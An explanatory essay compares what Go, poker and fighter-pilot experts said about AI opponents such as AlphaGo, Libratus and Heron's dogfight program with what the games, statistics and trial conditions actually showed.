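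Lee said he was in shock and had been burdened by an early mistake. The commentator Kim Sung-ryong said AlphaGo had played like a professional "with the emotional element carved out". He was right about the missing emotion, but his comparison with a human professional was harder to defend after the next day's game.

Lee has since given a more detailed account of the opening in his memoir, which is summarised in The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*. He recalls that AlphaGo had looked no better than an amateur in the games against Fan, but that ten turns into game 1 he could sense it had become strong. The memoir came out in August 2025, according to the bookseller Librairie Coréenne's page *Lee Sedol, Reading the Numbers of Life* (2025).

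He was right that the program had changed, and a top professional may well be able to tell from ten turns. But he wrote this nine years later, knowing the result, and his memory of his earlier view has shifted. In February 2016 he placed AlphaGo only slightly below himself, well above "no better than an amateur". After game 3 he also said that he had underestimated the program in game 1, so whatever he sensed in the opening does not seem to have changed his mind enough.

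### Game 2 and move 37

On move 37, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players usually do this to stones on the third line from the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth, which players conventionally thought gave the opponent too much territory underneath.

Quartz's *It's not a human move*, which takes its title from Fan Hui's verdict, reports that some viewers thought the move must be a glitch. Fan came to find it beautiful as well as strange. On the day of the move, Shenoute passed on second-hand reports in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* that one of AlphaGo's moves had made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh.

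AlphaGo's data supported Fan's view that a human would be unlikely to play the move. Google put the chance at 1 in 10,000. Maddison explained that AlphaGo has a policy network that imitates human preferences and suggests moves to examine. The program then searches ahead from those moves and evaluates the resulting positions with its value network. Here, the unlikely move kept leading to good positions, so the search overrode the initial preference.

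The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. To judge its quality, we need a later, stronger engine such as KataGo. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would first have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo also learned from self-play, in much the same way as AlphaGo, so it could share some of AlphaGo's errors, but its agreement makes it very unlikely that the move was a glitch.

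There is less evidence that move 37 won the game. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* calls it the apparent turning point, but also quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo became increasingly confident in the second half of the game, which lasted 211 moves. The professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead. Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time. Ten years later, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that move 37, a single creative play, had signalled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. One good move in a board game is weak evidence for such a general claim, whatever DeepMind's later work may have achieved.

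Lee seems to have followed the game better than the commentators did. "At no time did I feel that I was leading," he said afterwards. But he had no way of knowing how much better it was possible to play, and he was too generous in calling AlphaGo's play "near-perfect". Some 18 months later, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had beaten the exact version that played Lee by 100 games to none, under the same match conditions.

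### Game 3: Lee tries his own style

Redmond thought Lee had spent the first two games looking for a weakness in the computer instead of playing in his usual way. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's running account of the match, quotes Redmond as saying that in game 3 Lee was "definitely playing his own game". Lee confirms in his memoir that he chose an aggressive opening because he expected the program to struggle with it.

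AlphaGo survived the attack and then a large ko fight, in which the players repeatedly recapture the same point and need threats elsewhere on the board to continue. There had been no ko fight in the first two games, and some observers had wondered whether AlphaGo could handle one. Lee Hyunwook, a Korean 8-dan, said after the game that the program had played almost perfectly.

Lee apologised to the public, saying that he had missed chances in game 2 and that the pressure had been too great in game 3. The missed chances seem at odds with the near-perfect opponent he had described two days earlier. He had since had time to go over the game, which may partly explain the difference.

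### Game 4 and move 78

In the fourth game, AlphaGo had Black and a comfortable position when Lee played between two black stones in the centre, at L11. AlphaGo answered at K10, but its play soon deteriorated and it eventually resigned. Redmond called Lee's move "really brilliant", and Gu Li described it as divine. The estimated chance of a human playing this move was also 1 in 10,000.

Others doubted the move within hours. A contributor to apetresc's forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) reported that Hajin Lee and Kim Myungwan, a 9-dan, could not find a way to make it work if Black answered correctly. In *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* (2018), luigi recalls that Kim's answer was L10, directly below Lee's stone. KataGo's analysis supports their doubts. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), its calm reply keeps Black comfortably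 ahead.

Move 78 worked against AlphaGo, but it fails against the best reply, L10. The people who praised the move were right that it was very hard to answer. One of them, the professional An Younggil, admitted he had missed L10 while watching, and Luigi understood that Leela Zero, an open-source program from 2018, didn't find it either. But anyone who thought the move was objectively winning was wrong. Hassabis's first comment was probably the most accurate. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported that he placed the mistake at AlphaGo's move 79 and said the program didn't detect it until around move 87.

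The 1 in 10,000 figure may help to explain why AlphaGo was unprepared. When it searches, it chooses which move to examine next by adding two numbers: the average result of the move so far and a bonus for exploring it. Silver and colleagues give the bonus as

U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has examined the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. Among moves the search has not yet tried, one with P = 0.1 gets a bonus a thousand times as large as one with P = 0.0001. The formula comes from AlphaGo Zero, but this stage of the search was almost the same in earlier versions.

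AlphaGo had therefore probably spent very little of its search on L11 before Lee played there. It then replied in about a minute, its usual time, according to a chart that a contributor posted in the thread where Solomon, a strong amateur, was also analysing the move. This is only a plausible partial explanation. The same contributor thought the refutation might have been too deep for a longer search to help, and Maddison said it was difficult to tell which weakness had lost the game.

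Lee has explained the win in different ways. In a June 2020 television interview, reported in Kim's *Lee Sedol*, he said that luck had been on his side. In his memoir, he says he designed the move to induce a calculation error and would not have played it against a human. He felt afterwards that he had cheated. Solomon had disagreed with that kind of reading in 2016, arguing that L11 was the best move Lee had anyway. The memoir fits the later analysis well, though by 2025 Lee had had nine years to hear about L10. His accounts don't necessarily conflict, since he could have set a trap and still been lucky that AlphaGo fell into it.

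### Game 5 and the apparent blunder

Song Taegon, another 9-dan, thought Lee could now read AlphaGo better and expected a far closer fifth game. Lee had noticed that AlphaGo seemed stronger with White, and he asked to play Black because a win with Black would be worth more. Fan, who had access to AlphaGo's data for his commentary on the match, confirms in *Game 5* that the program favored White.

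Early in the game, AlphaGo let Lee capture a group of its stones in the bottom right. It looked like a repeat of the collapse two days earlier. Redmond called it a mistake, though one worth only about five points, and afterwards he described the game as close throughout. Fan's commentary gives AlphaGo's own estimates:

| Point in the game | AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances |
|---|---|
| Move 26 | 56% |
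| Move 58, giving up the group | Almost unchanged |
| Move 68 | Above 70% |
| Move 80 | 76% |
| Move 90 | 84% |
| Move 106 | 86% |
| Move 144 | 92% |

Fan agrees that the choice was foolish if the aim was to find the best local moves, and he thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to end the game early. But the captured stones were still useful to AlphaGo, which soon gained a large area along the bottom and went on to win. Its estimates could still be wrong, as they were for eight moves in game 4.

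Three times now, commentators had judged a game close while AlphaGo's own estimate gave it a clear advantage. They were often right about the score. In game 5, Lee was only about two and a half points behind when he resigned. But AlphaGo's value network was trained on wins and losses, so a win by half a point counted the same as a win by twenty. The program gained nothing by enlarging a lead and would give up points to make a win safer. The professionals read AlphaGo as they would a human player, who is usually in trouble when a lead shrinks.

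This kind of misreading may have hurt Lee as well. At move 79 he retreated to safety, when Fan thinks he would normally have pushed into the centre. Fan thinks Lee retreated mainly because he believed he was ahead after capturing the stones. Fan is guessing at Lee's state of mind from his expression and usual style, but AlphaGo's analysis also rated the move towards the centre higher.

### Was AlphaGo better than Lee?

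At the closing press conference, Lee said, "I don't feel that AlphaGo is necessarily better than me," and he thought that humans could do better. His cautious claim that AlphaGo was not necessarily better is hard to refute from the match alone, because a 4–1 score settles little about which player is stronger.

Later versions won much more heavily:

| Version | Results against professionals | Elo rating |
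|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 5–0 against Fan Hui in formal games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | 60–0 online, 3–0 against Ke Jie | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | None | 5,185 |

The ratings are from Silver and colleagues. If we treat Master's 60 online games as a single match, the same calculation as for the earlier short matches gives it at least a 94% chance of winning each game, or a lead of at least 480 Elo points. Those games were fast, which probably favoured the machine. But in May 2017 Master also won all three of its full-length games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Before the Seoul match, Ke Jie had predicted that Lee would win.

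Ke Jie lost the first game by only half a point, but for the reason already given, that margin is weak evidence of how close he came to winning. A later game of the match provides better evidence. After it, David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said that the program had rated the position as balanced until near the end. So a top professional could stay level with Master for much of a game, even though he lost every time.

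By then Ke Jie was using AlphaGo's ideas himself. Google's *アルファ碁、次の一手* describes how he began the match by invading the corner early, a strategy that AlphaGo favoured but few professionals used. This is more convincing than praise, because a player who adopts a move in an important game risks his own result on it. Song had correctly said after game 4 in Seoul that people were rethinking moves they used to regard as bad.

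None of this directly tests Lee's verdict, which was about the version he had played. That version was rated 1,119 points below Master, and its 4–1 win over Lee is the only result against a human that places it on the scale. The games themselves are more informative. AlphaGo won four of the five, and in the one it lost, the fourth, it led comfortably until it missed a reply that some professionals also missed. It was probably the better player, by something like the 240 points that a 4–1 score suggests, though nobody can say exactly how much.

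Lee may also have meant skill in a narrower sense, leaving out nerves and fatigue. Hassabis had said before the match that AlphaGo's main advantage was its immunity to these, and Lee blamed pressure for his play in game 3. That would be a fair distinction, but a match result measures steadiness and skill together. If Lee was predicting that humans could catch up, Master's results disproved the prediction within a year.

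### Lee's later reflections

Lee retired in 2019, calling AI an entity that could not be defeated. In *8 years later*, a 2024 essay for Google, he admitted that he had underestimated how powerful AI could be and had expected an easy victory in what he took for a casual experiment. Google had an obvious interest in publishing this, but his account matches the forecasts he made at the time.

The same year, Lee gave the most specific description of playing AlphaGo. Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports him saying that Go players talk about the rhythm of a game, and that AlphaGo had none. Fan had also compared the program to a wall eight years earlier, but he meant that it was strong and stable, which game 4 showed to be only partly true. Lee meant that nothing came back to him from the other side of the board. He had expected something like this before the first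 game, when he said he would be unable to read his opponent's mind and might feel as if he were playing alone. He also recalled feeling more at ease after losing three games, so he may have been under less pressure when he won the fourth.

Lee Sedol's more recent remarks are mostly about Go and society. In July 2024, he told The New York Times that the awe people once felt for originality had largely vanished since AI arrived (Asia Economy, *Lee Sedol*, 2026). In his memoir, he accepts that AlphaGo found moves that convention had kept humans from considering, but complains that Go now has a predetermined answer and that players mostly study what the programs do. He met Hassabis again at an event in Seoul in April 2026 (The Korea Times, *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match*, 2026). He said there that everything had changed after AlphaGo and that he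 had realised how narrow his perspective had been (Asia Economy, *Lee Sedol*, 2026). In a speech in July 2026, he named conviction, philosophy and narrative as things that belong only to humans (Jo, *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*, 2026).

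## What did poker professionals say about Libratus and other programs, and what did the hands show?

When Lee Sedol lost a game to AlphaGo, he could be sure that its moves had beaten his. A poker player who loses to a program can't be as sure that it played better, because luck in the cards often makes good decisions lose and bad ones win.

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards. Five shared cards then appear face up, first three together, then a fourth, then a fifth. The players bet before the first three and again after each stage. They can fold, match the other's bet or raise by any amount up to all their chips. Before each hand, one player must bet a small blind and the other a big blind. In the matches against the programs Claudico and Libratus, the blinds were 50 and 100 chips, and each player began every hand with 20,000.

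Players measure a winning rate in big blinds per 100 hands, and professionals consider 5, or a twentieth of a big blind per hand, a sizable margin. Luck typically moves the result of a single hand by several hundred times that much, which makes a normal edge hard for a player to feel. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, analysed hands that professionals played against DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta. For the 11 players with about 3,000 hands each, the standard deviation (the typical distance of one hand's result from the average) was between 16 and 28 big blinds.

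### Claudico's strange bets

Noam Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm built the poker program Claudico at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). In April and May 2015 it played 80,000 hands against Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, all among the top specialists in the game. The four players had been confident of crushing it, according to the CMU press release *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"* (Walters and Watts, 2015).

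Claudico often "limped", or opened by just matching the big blind, a play that poker books associate with bad players. Its bets ranged from a tenth of the pot to more than ten times the pot. During the match, Dong Kim told the Los Angeles Times that the players were "very mindful that it does these bizarre things" (*Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros*, 2015). Polk said afterwards that betting $19,000 to win $700 "just isn't something that a person would do".

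Some of these bets were better than they looked. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, reports that Claudico limped with nearly 10% of its hands and, according to the players' own analysis, seems to have made a profit on them. Polk's objection to the huge bets was more specific: Claudico bluffed with the wrong cards. If three of the shared cards are spades, it is better to bluff while holding a spade, because the opponent is then less likely to have a flush. Claudico ignored this because it treated equally weak hands as identical. Ganzfried and his colleagues had noticed the same flaw and removed the largest bets partway through the match. But Dong Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' analysis, those bets had been winning chips. The bets could have made money and still been worse than they should have been, and the sample was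 small.

Polk was also right about what he considered Claudico's biggest weakness. The program had prepared responses to a limited number of bet sizes and rounded any other bet to one of them. In one hand it had put in nearly 10,000 chips, but because of rounding it was using a strategy meant for about 7,000. It folded, although it needed to win only about a quarter of the time for a call to be profitable. Ganzfried went through the log with Polk, who agreed that the fold would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size its strategy was meant for. Polk also correctly thought that Claudico played best after the last shared card, the only stage where it calculated a new strategy during the hand, though he might have guessed this from its long pauses there.

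### Was it a statistical tie?

The humans won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Spice and Watts (2015) called this a "statistical tie" in CMU's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, and Sandholm insisted it was a draw. Polk told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't think the scientists would "have the same attitude" if the result had been reversed.

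Ganzfried writes that the result was significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level. If he used a two-sided test, the 95% interval for the humans' true advantage ran from just below zero to around 19 big blinds per 100 hands. The result therefore fits an advantage of 18 about as well as it fits no advantage. Calling it a "tie" is misleading, because the humans were probably better, though by an uncertain amount.

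Polk cited the humans' good win ratio, which was weaker evidence than he thought. They had finished ahead on nine of the 13 full days, but a fair coin would come up heads at least nine times in 13 tosses about 13% of the time. The individual results were even less informative. Li won 529,033 chips and Les lost 80,482, but over 20,000 hands luck alone typically moves a player's total by about 280,000 chips.

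Polk called Claudico a good player, but not a top-notch one. The players had also seen its predecessor, and Les said the program had made huge advances in eight months. This suggested to Spice and Watts that it might need only another year to become clearly better than professionals, but it took about 20 months. Unlike most of the Go professionals who judged AlphaGo from its games against Fan Hui, Les had compared two versions, so he had some idea of how fast the program was improving.

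### Libratus, from confidence to "it could see my cards"

Libratus, a later program by Brown and Sandholm, played 120,000 hands in January 2017 against Dong Kim, Les, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Brown said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* that betting sites had made Libratus a 4:1 underdog. Afterward, Les said he had expected the match to be "a lot closer", Communications of the ACM reported.

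Libratus led for the first three days, but by the end of the sixth day the humans had reduced its lead to about 50,000 chips. "We were feeling really confident!" Les recalled in *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros*. That night they reviewed the hands, as they did every night, and decided to reraise with every hand. They would never have done this online, but they had reason to think that one size of reraise would work well against the program. The plan went badly, and Les and Dong Kim attributed some of the loss to bad luck. That is plausible, but they had no way of knowing how much of it was luck.

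When McAulay and the other players played online, they used software that displayed statistics about their opponents, but they didn't have it in the casino. Without the numbers, McAulay said, "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not". When they wondered whether Libratus was folding less often, they could never be sure.

About halfway through the match, Dong Kim told Wired that he felt as if he were playing someone who was cheating, "like it could see my cards". Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker* quotes the remark and his explanation that he wasn't accusing it of cheating and that it was "just that good". Libratus couldn't see his cards during a hand. Both sides received the full hand histories each evening, including folded cards, but according to Brown and Sandholm (2017), the program's overnight improvements used only the players' actions, not their cards.

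The way Libratus mixed strong hands and bluffs may explain the feeling. Les described it betting $19,000 into a pot of about $2,000, in a video that GeekWire (2017) quoted. If a player bets b into a pot of P, an opponent who calls wins P + b against a bluff and loses b against a strong hand. Calling and folding are worth the same when the share of bluffs is

q = b/(P + 2b)

For Les's example this gives 19,000/40,000, or 47.5%. No rule for when to call helps against that mixture. About half of the opponent's calls will be against strong hands, and he will also fold to many bluffs, so it may well seem to him that the program knows what he holds. Libratus only approximated such a balance, but that may have been enough to give this impression. Dong Kim was also losing when he described it, which would make any opponent seem better informed.

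He said later that people usually have one or two bet sizes for a situation, whereas Libratus had perhaps 10 or 15, some of them in places where he had thought they made no sense. Claudico had bet in much the same way, and the players had found it bizarre. They changed their minds after they started losing to this style of betting, though Libratus also used it better. In the last two betting rounds it evaluated every hand individually, so it no longer grouped good bluffing cards with bad ones.

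### What the program did overnight

As the match went on, the players suspected that Libratus was adapting to their styles while they played, or playing differently against each of them. Chou said its ability "to just learn every day and get better" surprised him most.

Before the match, a supercomputer had calculated a strategy for a simplified version of the game with a limited set of bet sizes. Libratus normally followed this strategy in the first two betting rounds and, like Claudico, rounded other bets to a nearby size. From the third round on, it calculated a response to the exact bet. The overnight process dealt with the rounding errors in the first round:

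1. During the day, the program recorded the sizes of all four players' bets as fractions of the pot. A bet of size x between two prepared sizes, A and B, added the smaller of x − A and B − x to that gap's score. Gaps scored highly if players often bet in them, far from both ends.
2. In the evening, it picked the two gaps with the highest scores and chose a new size within each, equal to (A + B + 2AB)/(A + B + 2). Between half the pot and the whole pot, for example, the new size would be 0.71 of the pot.
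3. Overnight, the supercomputer calculated how to respond to each new size. The calculation also allowed the opponent to make an ordinary bet instead, so it didn't assume that he would use the new size with every hand.
4. In the morning, if the calculation had settled down well enough, Libratus added the response to its strategy. It then used it against anyone who bet close to that size.

By the end, Libratus was playing about half of its hands with strategies from this process. The players had been probing it with different bet sizes, which revealed which responses to improve.

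Modelling the players would have meant, for example, estimating how often Dong Kim bluffed and then calling him more. That can win more chips, but it gives the opponent a chance to change his habits and profit from the program's assumptions. In *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm describe the aim as playing closer to equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only his own. The new responses were meant to work against everyone, including people Libratus had never played.

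*How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* says flatly that the players' theories were wrong. That is right about the main process, but Brown and Sandholm mention two exceptions. Libratus switched between several prepared strategies, partly according to how the humans opened. Each night it also calculated a third response, to the day's most common bet size, and this one did assume the opponent favoured that size. Libratus used it only against a player who had bet that amount the last eight times he bet in the same situation. The players changed their bet sizes almost daily, so this response hardly mattered.

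The players had another reason to think Libratus was adapting to them. In the later rounds of each hand, it randomly changed all its bet sizes by up to 8%, so they kept seeing new ones. They were right that it was improving and that their play was guiding the improvement. But it was learning which bets it handled badly, and it learned very little about them as players.

### How much could a player learn in a day?

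Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.147 per hand. If the standard deviation of a single hand is 20 big blinds, roughly the middle of the range that Cloud and Laber found in the DeepStack match, then over n hands the expected gain is 0.147n and the typical effect of luck is 20√n. Each player averaged 1,500 hands a day, so Libratus's expected daily gain against each player was about 220 big blinds, while luck would typically shift the result by about 775 in either direction.

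| Period | Hands | Libratus's expected gain, in big blinds | Typical luck, in big blinds | Chance that the human side is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player's day | 1,500 | 220 | 775 | 39% |
| The team's day | 6,000 | 880 | 1,550 | 28% |
| One player's whole match | 30,000 | 4,410 | 3,460 | 10% |
| The whole match | 120,000 | 17,640 | 6,930 | 0.5% |

So even if Libratus had been equally strong throughout, each player would have had a winning day about two times in five. Libratus's expected gain is smaller than the typical swing from luck until about 18,500 hands, or 12 days of one player's play. Good days like the sixth were bound to happen, and a player could easily have thought one meant he had found a weakness.

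The reported result was stronger than the table suggests. Brown and Sandholm give a significance of 99.98%, which means the margin was about three and a half standard deviations. That implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand instead of 20, probably because the organisers took steps to reduce luck. The calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides changed their play during the match.

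Les said Libratus was getting better "every single day". *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* gives the lead at two points during the match, so we can roughly check his claim if we assume an even pace of 6,000 hands a day.

| Days | Chips won by Libratus | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 50,000 | 1.4 |
| 7–14 | 700,000 | 14.6 |
| 15–20 | 1,016,000 | 28.2 |

Luck typically swings the result of a hand by 14 big blinds, so each rate is uncertain by about 7 either way and the rise is probably real. But we can't tell how much of it was due to the overnight improvements, because the players had also lost chips on their reraising plan, and by the last week they were tired and hurrying to finish. Dong Kim said near the end that he had been upset and had made "a lot of big mistakes".

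Polk, who did not play this time, called the match "an absolute beatdown" and said that the humans had lost at about 2.5 times the rate at which Claudico had. Their losing rate was in fact 1.6 times Claudico's. Polk's figure is roughly the ratio of the chip totals, but the second match had 50% more hands.

### Taking luck out of the result

Both matches used mirrored hands. The organisers put the humans in pairs and used each deal twice, once with each partner, swapping the human's and the program's cards the second time. In the Libratus match, when the players had bet all their chips before the last card, the organisers also averaged the result over every card that could still come.

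These methods deal only with the luck of the cards. Good players also vary their actions at random, and a bluff can happen to come at the right moment. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that corrects for the program's random choices as well. In simplified form, it is

corrected result = chips won − sum of (v after what happened − average v over what could have happened)

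Here v is an estimate of how many chips the position is worth to the program. If the last card gives the program a flush, v rises, and the method subtracts the increase. If the program's strategy was to bluff 30% of the time and it happened to bluff, the method subtracts whatever that choice gained or lost compared with the average. It also averages over the private cards the program could have held, given how it had played. The corrections average zero even if v is inaccurate, so they don't favour either side, but a more accurate v removes more luck.

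In a test with programs, correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation from 13 big blinds per hand to about 10.6, and AIVAT reduced it to 4. With AIVAT, the same precision takes about a tenth as many hands. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that the program won 49 big blinds per 100 hands over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. That result was more than four standard deviations from zero, and more than 20 with AIVAT. Brown and Sandholm point out that these professionals didn't specialise in the two-player game, so they weren't as strong as Libratus's opponents, however clear the result.

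### Pluribus lost chips and still came out ahead

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, played six-player poker. In its main experiment it sat with five human players at a time for 10,000 hands. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, set out the results, given here in big blinds per 100 hands:

| Measure | Pluribus's result | Standard error |
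|---|---|---|
| Chips won or lost | −7.0 | 8.8 |
| Corrected with AIVAT | +4.8 | 2.5 |

An opponent who judged Pluribus by the chips it won or lost would have thought it a slightly losing player. The result corrected for luck suggests that it played well enough to win at a rate professionals would respect, but that bad luck in its cards and in the timing of its random choices outweighed its edge.

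The correction depends on the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions, and only the builders had those. Kim and Sandholm didn't, so they could correct only for the cards. Their estimates were all negative, but the standard errors were 7.5 or more, too large to settle whether Pluribus was winning.

They also show how someone could abuse the method. By adjusting v after seeing the hands, they made every player in the experiment appear to have won, and then to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance each time. They stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct, and that analysts should set v before seeing the data.

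Even the corrected result is only 1.9 standard errors above zero. That passes a one-sided test at the 95% level, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning, but narrowly fails a two-sided test. If Ganzfried's figures for Claudico come from a two-sided test, the evidence that Pluribus beat its opponents is about as strong as the evidence that the humans beat Claudico. Polk's remark about the shoe being on the other foot was fair, because Kim and Sandholm say the Pluribus result showed that the program was superhuman, whereas CMU had called the Claudico result a tie.

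## What did pilots say about AI in air combat, and what did the trials test?

Luck matters less in a simulated dogfight than in a hand of poker, but the simulator can give one side an advantage. A pilot who loses to a program has to work out whether it flew better or just had an easier aircraft to fly, better information or a gun that hit more easily.

The kind of pilot also matters. Operational fighter pilots train to win fights, and those who have described fighting an AI mostly fought it in simulators. Test pilots check how new aircraft behave. Some have sat in a real jet while an AI flew it, but they were there to supervise the program rather than fight it.

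### NASA's automated opponent

In the early 1970s NASA's Langley Research Center had a simulator in which two pilots could fight each other. Each sat in a cockpit inside a 40-foot sphere, which showed him the sky, the ground and the other aircraft. A program called the Adaptive Maneuvering Logic (AML) could replace one of them. Burgin, Fogel and Phelps (1975), in *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program*, describe how it chose each move:

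1. It fitted a curve through the opponent's recent positions and extended it to predict where he would be.
2. It predicted its own position after each of several trial manoeuvres.
3. For each manoeuvre it answered 12 yes-or-no questions, such as "Am I behind the opponent?"
4. It usually gave every question the same weight, so it flew the manoeuvre with the most favourable answers.

In December 1973 the program fought 15 engagements against a Navy pilot who had flown about 150 missions over Vietnam in the F-4, the aircraft both sides were simulating. The winner was whichever aircraft spent longer behind the other. The program won nine, lost four and drew two. Five days later it won ten, lost three and drew one against a NASA engineer who had probably flown more F-4 fights in that simulator than anyone else. If the two sides had been equal and the fights independent, the program would have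 had about a 1.4% chance of winning at least 19 of the 26 fights that weren't draws.

That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the scoring was crude. Four of the Navy pilot's fights were decided by an advantage of less than a second, and five ended early because his aircraft went into a spin. The program's aircraft could roll quickly in a hard turn at low speed, which would probably have made a piloted F-4 spin. Burgin and colleagues write that losing pilots tried to "find some excuse" and could easily point to this difference. They also acknowledge that the program often gained its advantage this way, so the pilots' complaint was a fair criticism of the test.

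Later work suggests that easier handling wasn't the whole explanation. Hankins (1979), in *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations*, evaluated two versions that made decisions the same way, one controlling a very complete aircraft model and the other a much simpler one. Both did extremely well against highly trained US fighter pilots.

One pilot told the AML team that he wouldn't have noticed from the way the aircraft flew that no human was flying it. In the first tests, in 1972, pilots had complained that its movements were too jerky. The complaints stopped after the programmers smoothed the aircraft's rotation before displaying it. So the aircraft seemed human-flown partly because of a change to the display that had nothing to do with tactics.

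Pilots also said that the program sometimes made unexpected manoeuvres, which tended to confuse them. According to Burgin and colleagues, it occasionally chose a manoeuvre that it soon had to reverse, and these reversals often helped by confusing the opponent. A pilot could easily have mistaken the reversals for deliberate tactics.

### ALPHA and Gene Lee

Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and instructor, had been flying against simulated AI opponents since the early 1980s. In October 2015 he fought a program called ALPHA. *Beyond video games*, a University of Cincinnati press release (Reilly, 2016), reports that Lee never managed to shoot ALPHA down and that it shot him down every time in long engagements. "It seemed to be aware of my intentions," Lee said. He added that it reacted instantly when he changed his flight or fired a missile.

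Nick Ernest's company Psibernetix built ALPHA using a method called a genetic fuzzy tree. The "tree" splits a fight into smaller decisions, such as which tactics to use, when to fire and how to evade. "Fuzzy" refers to if-then rules that use loose terms such as "close" and "far". "Genetic" refers to the training, in which the team generated many random versions, tested them against a hand-tuned one and combined the best performers into the next generation. The finished program could process its sensor data and make decisions for four aircraft in less than a millisecond.

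Nothing in that description involves inferring the other pilot's intentions. If ALPHA followed a rule to turn away as soon as a missile appeared, it would look much the same from Lee's cockpit. Lee was right that ALPHA reacted very fast, and he had flown against enough other programs to notice the difference. But his remark about intentions described only how ALPHA seemed to him, and the published account of the program doesn't support a stronger reading.

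ALPHA may also have seemed to anticipate Lee because he had helped to build it. He advised Psibernetix on tactics and manoeuvring, and the team entered his advice directly as rules, so he was partly fighting his own ideas about how a good pilot should fly. His role also means that the main witness to ALPHA's strength had contributed to the project.

Lee said that an experienced pilot could usually beat earlier AI opponents, and that none had kept up with the pressure and pace of combat. That may be true of the ones he had flown against, but NASA's program had beaten experienced pilots in another simulator more than 40 years earlier.

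The press release doesn't say how many times Lee fought ALPHA. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL-Funded AI Beats Fighter Pilots in Simulated Dogfights* describes tests in which 12 fighter pilots flew with and against ALPHA. Its aircraft could turn at only 1.9 g (1.9 times the force of gravity) and had a top speed 200 knots lower than the humans' aircraft. Its missiles also had a shorter range, and only the humans had support from a radar plane. Ernest said that ALPHA still won many fights, but the article doesn't give the number of losses.

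If Ernest's account is accurate, ALPHA's wins didn't come from having a better aircraft. But these handicaps didn't slow its decisions. Route Fifty's *When AI goes Top Gun* (2016) quotes a paper by ALPHA's developers that presents slow human reactions as an opportunity for AI. We therefore can't tell from the tests whether ALPHA had better tactics or carried out ordinary ones much faster. Ernest himself warned, "This is not reality."

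### AlphaDogfight: five fights against Banger

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to prepare for a larger programme called Air Combat Evolution (ACE). Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s. ACE started with dogfights because pilots have to master basic manoeuvres before they learn more complicated missions, as one team explained in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021).

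The programs could barely fly at the first trial, in November 2019. By the second, in January, pilots thought some of what they did "looked a lot like basic fighter maneuvers", the ACE programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said in Aviation Week's *DARPA*. But the program that won in August, from the small company Heron Systems, relied on a tactic that pilots rarely use. It flew straight at its opponent, fired head-on and turned away at the last moment. Resemblance to human pilots in January was therefore a poor guide to what would win.

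In the final, on 20 August 2020, Heron's program fought an F-16 pilot known only by the call sign Banger. He flew for the District of Columbia Air National Guard, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*). Justin Mock, a commentator for DARPA, expected "a really close fight" (The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020)).

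Heron's program beat Banger 5–0. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Banger never fired a shot, even though he had watched the program's earlier fights. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander wrote that the program made 15 valid gun attacks and Banger made none.

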